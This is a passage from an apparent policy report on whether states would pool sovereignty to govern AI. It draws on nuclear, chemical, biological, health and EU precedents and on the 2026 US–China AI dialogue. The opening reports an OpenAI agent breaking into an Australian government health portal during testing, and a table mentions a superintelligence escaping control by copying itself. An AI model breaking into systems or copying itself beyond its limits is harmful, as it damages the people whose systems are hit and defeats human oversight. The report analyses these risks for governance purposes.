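| OpenAI knew, but Australia did not | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days | A deadline for reporting |
| An agency had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A named official to contact |

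OpenAI sent its warning to a public tip mailbox, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The company said it had needed the weeks before that to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Once Australia knew of the intrusion, it could do a lot under its own authority. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and asked for the data to be moved to a safer site. The taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime, though hacking laws are usually written for a person who meant to break in. The government also plans an AI safety law for 2027. It could have replaced the outdated portal years earlier without anyone else's permission. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why the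 government's systems had missed the intrusion.

But Australia had no say over how OpenAI tested the agent. Without American help, its officials could not search the company's offices or seize its records, so they depended largely on what OpenAI chose to send them.

An international rule that required developers to report such a breach within 72 hours of finding it would have warned Australia by 15 August, at least 26 days sooner. That would still have been 57 days after the break-in. Australia could impose this duty by itself on any company that does business there, so the international rule would matter most for companies that don't, and for countries too small to pressure OpenAI.

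Preventing the breach would have required a rule about the test, such as a ban on open internet access for an agent without the usual safeguards. Only the United States could have enforced such a rule against OpenAI directly. Australia would have had a right to it only if the United States had accepted a common standard, and perhaps let outsiders check that American laboratories followed it. The companies promised something similar in the White House accord five days after Australia announced the breach, but under the accord they report problems to their own boards.

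### Spread, numbers and second chances

Learning of the breach 83 days late was tolerable for Australia because stolen file names do not multiply. If the agent had instead helped someone release a virus whose cases doubled every week, one infection would have become about 3,700 in that time. RAND researchers find that resilience matters more as AI accidents become more severe and spread more easily. Early warning from abroad also matters more in such cases, and a country cannot produce it by itself.

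The number of actors matters as much. Ten governments that threaten each other have 45 relationships to manage, compared with one for two governments. A government also has to know whom to threaten. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise the problem and combine MAIM with controls to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

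| Danger | How it spreads | Who could cause it | Whether states could correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an AI agent | Through connected systems | Any developer of capable agents | Usually |
| Nuclear war | By retaliation, then smoke and famine | Nine states | Before launch, but hardly after |
| Engineered pandemic | From person to person | A few laboratories now, perhaps many people later | In part, if defences are ready |
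| Loss of control over a superintelligence | By copying itself | A few leading developers at first | Perhaps never |

Much of the dispute about sovereignty follows from a disagreement about AI itself. Mazarr expects gradual progress and setbacks from which countries can recover, so he can reasonably leave it to states to contain the danger. Scher and the other MIRI researchers expect that the first serious mistake with superintelligence could be the last, so a late warning would be useless.

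The answer may also change over time. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, more groups will be able to build one, and deterrence between Washington and Beijing will offer less and less protection.

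## Whether states would agree and stay

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. No government has made an offer of that size since. This is the best evidence on whether great powers would give up a dangerous technology, but historians still disagree about how to interpret it.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

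The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, created a commission to work out how to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, headed the committee that prepared his government's proposal, and five consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group of consultants. Its most influential member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

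The State Department published the consultants' report in March. They rejected a treaty that relied mainly on inspection. If states could own enrichment plants and merely promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to follow the material through every plant, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen. They proposed barring states from the dangerous activities. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. States and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive isotopes for hospitals.

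The report's rules would have made cheating much easier to recognise, because a national enrichment plant would itself have been a violation. Under an ordinary treaty, an inspector who finds such a plant still has to show that its owner wants bombs. The Authority would also have spread its plants among several countries. If a government had seized the ones on its soil, everyone would have noticed, and other countries would still have had plants on theirs.

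The report contained no penalties because the consultants relied on this warning to give other countries time to respond. They were too hopeful about "denaturing", a way of treating nuclear material so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch thought a law without punishment was worthless. On 14 June he told the UN commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted to suspend the veto only for atomic violations, but the Soviet Union had insisted on the veto when it joined the UN. Acheson thought suspending the veto was pointless, since only a war could stop a great power that broke the agreement.

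Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to do things in the opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | International control, starting with a survey of raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons, and destruction of all stocks within three months |
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The international authority | Each state |
| Who checks | International inspectors | Left for later talks; in 1947 Moscow accepted periodic inspection of declared plants |
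| Who punishes | The Security Council, without a veto | Each state under its own laws, with the Council's veto intact |
| Who takes the larger risk at the start | The Soviet Union, which opens its territory while America still has bombs | The United States, which destroys its bombs before anyone can check on others |

On 1 July, while the commission was still discussing the two plans, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

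### Why the plan failed

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway argues that Stalin wanted a bomb to restore the balance of power. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build it within two weeks of Hiroshima, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. If Holloway is right, Stalin would have rejected the plan even if it had been better worded.

Other historians find more fault with Washington. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), points out that the American plan would have preserved the US monopoly throughout the transition, and concludes that neither side was ready to take the risks an agreement required. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) stresses that American officials expected their monopoly to last much longer than it did, which gave them little reason to make concessions. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the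 Cold War* (2008), emphasise espionage. News of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946 made it very hard for any American politician to propose sharing atomic knowledge.

These explanations can all be partly true. The early start of the Soviet project is the strongest evidence that the plan was hopeless. But a government can begin a project as insurance and still trade it away later, and nobody offered Stalin terms that would have tested whether he would do so.

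Better terms would have been hard to find because the exchange was difficult to divide into small steps. Suppose each side must give up something worth 100 to it. If one side goes first, it could lose all 100 if the other breaks its word. If they take turns in 20 equal steps, neither side risks more than 5 at a time. But the Soviet Union had no bombs to give up in stages. It could offer only access, and a survey of its mines and factories would have shown American bombers where to strike. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, and giving up the last one would have mattered far more than giving up the first.

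The voting rule also put Moscow at a greater disadvantage than its wording suggested. Only Poland reliably voted with the Soviet Union in the commission, and the Soviet Union had no more support in the Security Council. Without a veto, it could expect to lose almost every vote on whether it had broken the agreement.

### How European states came to accept majority votes

In April 1951, six western European countries signed the Treaty of Paris, which let a common High Authority make binding decisions about their coal and steel, the basic materials of any European war. France wanted some control over German heavy industry before Germany recovered. West Germany, still under occupation, preferred rules that applied equally to all six over limits on itself alone. The United States encouraged the agreement and protected all six against the Soviet Union, so none had to fear that losing a vote would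 leave it defenceless.

They were not willing to do the same with their armies. The same six governments signed a treaty in 1952 to create a common European army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954.

Majority voting spread slowly even in economic matters. The Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community in 1957, provided for more of it from 1966. President de Gaulle withdrew France from most meetings in July 1965, partly to stop this. Six months later the six governments agreed that, when a member's very important interests were at stake, they would try for a reasonable time to find a solution acceptable to everyone. France held that talks must continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, but in practice each member came to have a veto. Voting became routine only after 1987, when governments wanted a single market and saw that they would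 never agree unanimously on the hundreds of laws it required. This was 36 years after the Treaty of Paris. Today most EU laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, while taxation, defence and most foreign policy still need unanimity.

The historian Alan Milward argued in *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992) that governments gave up these powers to strengthen themselves, because they could no longer provide the prosperity their voters expected by acting alone. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Andrew Moravcsik put more weight on bargains between commercial interests, and added that states pooled powers partly to make their promises to one another believable.

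In both accounts, governments expected their gains from winning votes to exceed their losses from being outvoted. Suppose a majority would pass 100 proposals, of which one government likes 80 and dislikes 20. Under unanimity, other governments' vetoes might leave only 30 of the 80. Majority voting then gives this government 50 more laws that it likes and 20 that it dislikes. It comes out ahead if the average loss is less than two and a half times the average gain.

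Majority voting works for food labels and steel subsidies because no single loss is ruinous. It doesn't work if losing one vote could leave a country open to attack. It would have worked very badly for the Soviet Union under Baruch's 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, because the Soviets would have disliked most of the proposals. A council on superintelligence would resemble the EU if its members often changed sides, but it would resemble Baruch's plan if the same bloc always outvoted China.

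### What Britain's exit shows

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. The pollster Michael Ashcroft surveyed more than 12,000 people on the day of the vote, and 49% of those who voted to leave said their main reason was the principle that Britain should make decisions about Britain. They objected to the loss of authority itself, whatever the EU decided to do with it.

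Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left the EU 34 months later, in January 2020, although the EU treaty envisages two years. It followed most EU rules until the end of 2020, and Northern Ireland still follows many of them for trade in goods. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the British government's official forecasts, assumes that leaving will make the country about 4% less productive in the long run. Leaving was slow and expensive, but nobody stopped Britain, and it recovered nearly all the powers it had pooled. By this report's definition, its membership therefore counts as pooling sovereignty rather than surrendering it.

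Britain had kept its own currency, which made leaving the EU easier. Greece had the same legal right to leave, but it used the euro and was in a weaker position. In 2015 its voters rejected the terms of a new international loan by 61% to 39%. Their government accepted similar terms within about a week, because refusing would probably have meant leaving the euro in the middle of a banking crisis.

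States don't always demand an exit clause before they join. The EU had none until 2009, when it already had 27 members. Governments may have assumed they could leave anyway, or thought they were unlikely to want to. They would probably be more cautious about an institution that could close a leading industry or inspect military sites.

### The pandemic agreement

COVID-19 was a severe test of whether a catastrophe makes states more willing to give up authority. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million more deaths than usual in 2020 and 2021. In December 2021 its members decided to negotiate an agreement on future pandemics, and they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland and Russia.

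The WHO Pandemic Agreement commits its parties to strengthen disease surveillance, share knowledge and improve access to vaccines. One clause states that nothing in the agreement lets the WHO change a country's laws or order measures such as lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. The clause addresses critics' claims, made for years, that the agreement would create those powers, but it also shows how little authority governments were willing to give up after a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

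The hardest question was what poorer countries would get in exchange for virus samples found on their territory. They wanted a guaranteed share of the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from those samples. Negotiators left this to an annex, with a target completion date of May 2026. States cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly has adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. No government could therefore ratify the main agreement when the Assembly adopted it, more than five years after the pandemic began.

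The United States had left the talks by then. In January 2025 Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO, with a year's notice. That July his government also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. The amendments created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio said the amendments risked interfering with America's sovereign right to make its own health policy.

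The amendments didn't let the WHO impose a policy on any country, since its emergency recommendations are not binding. The American complaint is stronger on procedure. Amendments to these regulations bind every party that does not reject them before a deadline, so the United States would have been bound if it had stayed silent. This procedure makes new rules much quicker to adopt than an ordinary treaty, and each country can still refuse. The American rejection shows that the right to refuse worked, and that a government may object on grounds of sovereignty even to an arrangement that takes away very little sovereignty.

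### After New START

New START was the last treaty that limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two rivals admitted each other's inspectors to their missile and bomber bases. A treaty on AI would require something close to this from the United States and China.

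Russia and the United States did not sustain their consent to New START, which limited their nuclear arsenals. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump preferred to negotiate a better treaty, and New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

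Trump also wants China to accept limits. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States and Russia each had around 4,000, not counting those awaiting dismantlement. Beijing has long argued that the other two should make deep cuts before it joins. An equal limit would either let China build up or require the other two to make drastic cuts, while unequal limits would make China's inferiority permanent. An AI treaty that froze the American lead would create a similar difficulty.

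There have been smaller signs of progress. Anews' *Trump touts outstanding personal relationship with Xi at meeting in Shenzhen, China* (2026) reported that Trump, Xi and Putin planned to hold three-way talks on 19 November. A joint statement by the three leaders covered nuclear risk reduction and the jurisdiction of international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). American and Chinese officers also met twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But the joint statement is not a treaty, and the American and Chinese militaries were still struggling to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents.

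The US constitution lets the president ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting approve it, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. The Senate approved New START with 71 votes, but in 1999 it rejected a ban on nuclear tests that the United States had helped to negotiate. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can usually abandon that more easily than a treaty.

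### The US–China dialogue on AI

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI safety, which requires no treaty. They made the decision at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Leaving them out made it easier to start talking, but it also removed the main thing the United States could offer in exchange for Chinese restraint.

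China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The White House then announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Asked whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese spokesman repeated that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

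Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists Bessent's aims for the dialogue as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. None would require either country to admit an inspector or stop a project.

The two governments confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that, Gilad Abiri suggested in a Caixin column that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

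Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told Fox News that both men wanted reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

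Trump and Xi's understanding that humans must take part in military decisions is wider than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no specific limits on military systems. A commander might have to approve every strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

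The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead and that Trump and Xi would meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has since warned against a "technological iron curtain". Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over chips could easily interrupt it.

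### What the public would accept

Many people are more willing than their governments to consider a world authority. Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries for *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024). They randomly varied their description of the world government to measure how each feature affected the answers. Some respondents read no details about it. Others read that it would be democratic, that it would deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, or both.

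Support for a world government rose when people knew it would be democratic, and also when they knew it would deal with global issues. With both features, a majority was in favour in every country surveyed except the United States. People apparently judge a world government by who would control it and what it could decide. The American exception matters because no world government could do much about nuclear weapons or AI without the United States.

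These answers do not show that people would vote for a real proposal. Nobody had to pay a tax, admit an inspector or obey a law passed by foreigners, and opponents in a real campaign would describe each of those losses in detail. People who approve of a democratic world government also might not approve of the MIRI draft, which would put two governments in charge.

Polls find wide support for international rules on AI. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 76% thought that AI needed international laws. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. A YouGov poll for ControlAI earlier that year found that 60% of British adults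 favoured banning AI smarter than humans.

Campaign groups paid for the last two polls, and the questions did not mention the possible drawbacks of a ban. A more useful poll would ask whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres in exchange for American inspectors in China. The existing results are still somewhat encouraging for leaders who want a treaty, because voters seem open to the idea, even if few have considered the drawbacks.

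### Whether a catastrophe must come first

Chatham House, the London think tank, says a lasting system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. It argues that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on its companies because it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine its confidential models and training. It adds that other governments care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it.

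Some of this is too pessimistic. Domestic regulation cannot protect Americans from an AI accident in China, which is presumably why Bessent wanted an alert system. China could also accept checks on how many chips it has and how it uses them without showing anyone the inside of a model. But the general prediction has some support from history.

| Agreement | What came before it | What states accepted | Time between them |
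|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community (1951) | Second World War | Binding decisions on two industries | 6 years |
| Hotline and partial test ban (1963) | Cuban missile crisis | A direct line, and a ban on most nuclear tests without inspectors | 8 to 10 months |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents (1986) | Chernobyl reactor accident | A duty to report accidents that could affect other countries | 5 months |
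| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Discovery of the ozone hole | Cuts in certain chemicals, with votes on speeding them up | 2 years |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | COVID-19 | Cooperation, with no WHO authority over national law | 5 years |

Catastrophes are clearly not enough to make states agree to global controls. COVID-19 killed millions, but states transferred very little authority in response, and Hiroshima did not persuade Moscow or Washington to give up the bomb. Catastrophes aren't always necessary either. The Cuban crisis killed few people, and the Montreal Protocol came before the worst harm. States also banned biological weapons in 1972 without first suffering a catastrophe from them, although that treaty has no inspectors.

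What states had to give up explains more of the differences. They acted within months when they only had to share information or stop something they could do without. The coal and steel treaty demanded much more, but its members gained economically, faced a common enemy and relied on an outside power for protection. The United States and China have no such protector. They would need a narrow agreement that leaves each able to defend itself, gives neither an early advantage and lets neither outvote the other on vital questions. This favours something like the MIRI draft's two-member council over a world parliament, even though the council is much less fair to everyone else.

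A frightening accident could change what each government thinks it has to lose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would rather work out the dangerous scenarios before that happens.

Waiting for an accident to push states into an agreement would be risky. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster that shocks governments into acting and a 1% chance of an unrecoverable one. The chance that the unrecoverable disaster comes first is about 1 in 6. If governments then need five years to reach an agreement, as they did after COVID-19, the total chance of an unrecoverable disaster before the agreement is about 21%. If they need only five months, it is about 17%.

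Governments can shorten that delay by preparing in advance. They agreed on the nuclear notification convention quickly after Chernobyl partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. Something similar may be possible for AI. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, thinks international action might be achievable on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). A review that could give the UN's AI bodies more power is not due until 2027 or 2028, but any member state can propose a resolution to the General Assembly before then.

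## Whether binding agreements restrain states

Preparing an agreement in advance is worth the trouble only if the states that sign it behave differently afterward. Researchers who have tried to measure this across many treaties found little change in most fields. But averages are a poor guide to treaties meant to prevent rare disasters, so the records of particular treaties matter at least as much.

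### What 224 evaluations found

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years, his team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They then pooled the 82 higher-quality studies.

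One study might measure child labour and another migration, so the researchers converted the results to Z-statistics, normally by dividing the estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A treaty that cut some harm by 10%, with a standard error of 5 points, would score 2, while one that cut it by only 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, would score 4.

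The team compared treaties in six fields, and only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. For example, child labour increased in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

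Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The two-state race would predict this result. In that race, restraint is the better choice once *d* × *F* exceeds 1, and oversight raises only *d*, the chance of detection. If nobody punishes a violator, *F* is zero, so better detection has no effect.

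Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date the treaty became law. This result is less welcome to supporters of binding treaties, and Hoffman's team infers that treaties work mainly through persuasion and shared norms.

These comparisons have a serious weakness, because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose 60 of 100 states join a ban on some weapon, and 54 of them never wanted it. The other 6 build it anyway, as do 30 of the 40 states that stay out. Then 90% of members and 25% of non-members go without the weapon, even if the treaty changed nobody's mind. When the worst offenders sign to improve their image, the comparison can instead understate the treaty's effect. Simmons and Hopkins, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), add that a treaty can both attract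 willing states and constrain them, so evidence that it attracts them does not rule out that it constrains them. The enforcement result has the same problem, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

The effect of treaties on rare catastrophes is even harder to study. Nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented, and when nearly every state has joined a treaty, few are left outside it for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may have effects that have not been rigorously studied.

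### Biological weapons: a promise without inspectors

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. It then expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

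The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could do little about them, because members could complain only to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989.

The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that mistake, though nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have stopped if they had believed the Americans. Governments negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research.

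Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention have probably kept their promise not to acquire biological weapons. But most never wanted them, so their compliance is weak evidence that the convention restrained them.

### Chemical weapons: inspectors, and what Syria kept

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have supervised the destruction of its members' chemical weapons. Members have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they declared, including the arsenals of two former enemies, the United States and Russia. The United States finished last, in 2023.

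The convention's boldest provision, the challenge inspection, has been much less useful. No member requested one in the convention's first 28 years. A government that asks for one may have to reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but the Syrian case suggests it did not deter a government prepared to take large risks.

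Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It joined to avoid air strikes by the United States and its allies, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Other countries then removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents, as Arms Control Today's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* reports. Yet President Assad's government kept part of its arsenal and went on using sarin and chlorine.

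By 2014 the inspectors had begun listing gaps in Syria's declaration, but Assad's government denied them access and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect him. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and 2018 after further chemical attacks. The convention's members waited until 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights.

Inspectors made their main discoveries after Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta, according to a UN summary of the disarmament chief's briefing to the Security Council. In August they confirmed the destruction of 42 empty bombs. By then Syria and the inspectors had settled seven of 26 open questions about the old declaration, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November that a team had since identified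 more equipment that was probably part of the programme. Syria's ambassador told Arms Control Today that he doubts his country can ever produce a completely accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

The Syrian operation was a partial success, because removing 1,308 tonnes probably saved many lives. It also shows that inspectors can know a declaration is false and still be unable to correct it.

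Great powers are harder to punish. Britain accuses Russia, a member of the convention, of using the nerve agent Novichok in England and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Britain's foreign ministry repeated the charge in an October 2026 speech, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Russia denies the accusations. The convention's members voted Russia off the OPCW's governing council in 2023, a mild penalty for what Britain alleges.

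### Nuclear safeguards in three countries

Iraq's case shows how much inspections depend on where inspectors may go. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared and found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at a site the agency had been visiting. The country and the agency were the same, so the most likely explanation for the difference is the wider powers, backed by Iraq's military defeat.

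South Africa built six nuclear bombs while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme two years later. Inspectors checked its production records and found no sign that it had kept any material. South Africa had decided to disarm when its border wars and apartheid were ending, so the treaty did not cause the disarmament, but inspections allowed other countries to believe that it had happened.

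Inspectors also did their job in North Korea, where in 1992 they found evidence that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, and left in 2003 after the deal collapsed. It tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions followed, but no state was willing to impose a high enough penalty, because China did not want the regime to collapse and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

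North Korea is the only country that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons and went on to test one. That is a better record than many people expected in the 1960s, when President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade or so. The treaty does not explain all of this restraint, because American security guarantees also discouraged countries such as Germany and Japan from building nuclear weapons.

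### Force as enforcement

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Iraq towards a slower and more difficult route to the bomb, but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme.

Weapons inspectors left Iraq in 1998 because the United States and Britain were about to bomb it, and they stayed away for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded, partly because it believed that Iraq had rebuilt its stocks of banned weapons. American search teams found no such stocks. The earlier inspections and sanctions had worked better than Washington realised, but this was harder to find out without inspectors in the country.

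Iran is the most recent case. In 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment and close inspection, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to them. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the following day, and the United States soon joined the attack. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

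Before the first strikes, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 it still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Enriched further, that could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but none of the bombed sites. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed shortly before the 2025 war and do not know exactly where it is, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

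The strikes had some effect. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no sign of repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025. But his agency can't vouch for places it hasn't visited, and it says it can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years.

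Force can therefore raise the penalty for cheating while making cheating harder to detect. If the threat of bombing doubles *F* from 2 to 4 but reduces *d* from 0.9 to 0.3, then *d* × *F* falls from 1.8 to 1.2. Iran now refuses to admit inspectors until the war is definitively over, and an Iranian deputy foreign minister suspects that the agency wants to assess how well American weapons worked. That suspicion may be convenient for Iran, but attacks have twice followed the agency's findings. Any treaty that combines inspections with a right to bomb, as the MIRI draft does, would give suspected states a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

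### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol has the best record of the four agreements. Every UN member has joined, and the parties have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. From 1990 parties could not import the listed chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export to them. A country that stayed out would have lost its foreign suppliers and customers. Richer members also set up a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes.

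Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been good but not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Other researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell. The scientists could detect and trace the emissions without access to factories because the chemical had spread through the atmosphere.

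### Ceded authority or low cost?

| Agreement | Authority states ceded | Cost of complying | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost none | Low for most members, high for the few that wanted the weapons | A large Soviet programme that lasted for about two decades |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspection of declared sites, and of others on request | Expensive destruction of weapons that most armies no longer valued | Destruction of all declared stocks, but Syria hid some |
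| Nuclear safeguards | Inspection, mostly of declared material until 1997 | Very high for states that fear an attack | One member left and built bombs; Iraq and Iran violated their obligations |
| Montreal Protocol | Votes on the pace of cuts | Low once industry had substitutes | Near-complete phase-out |

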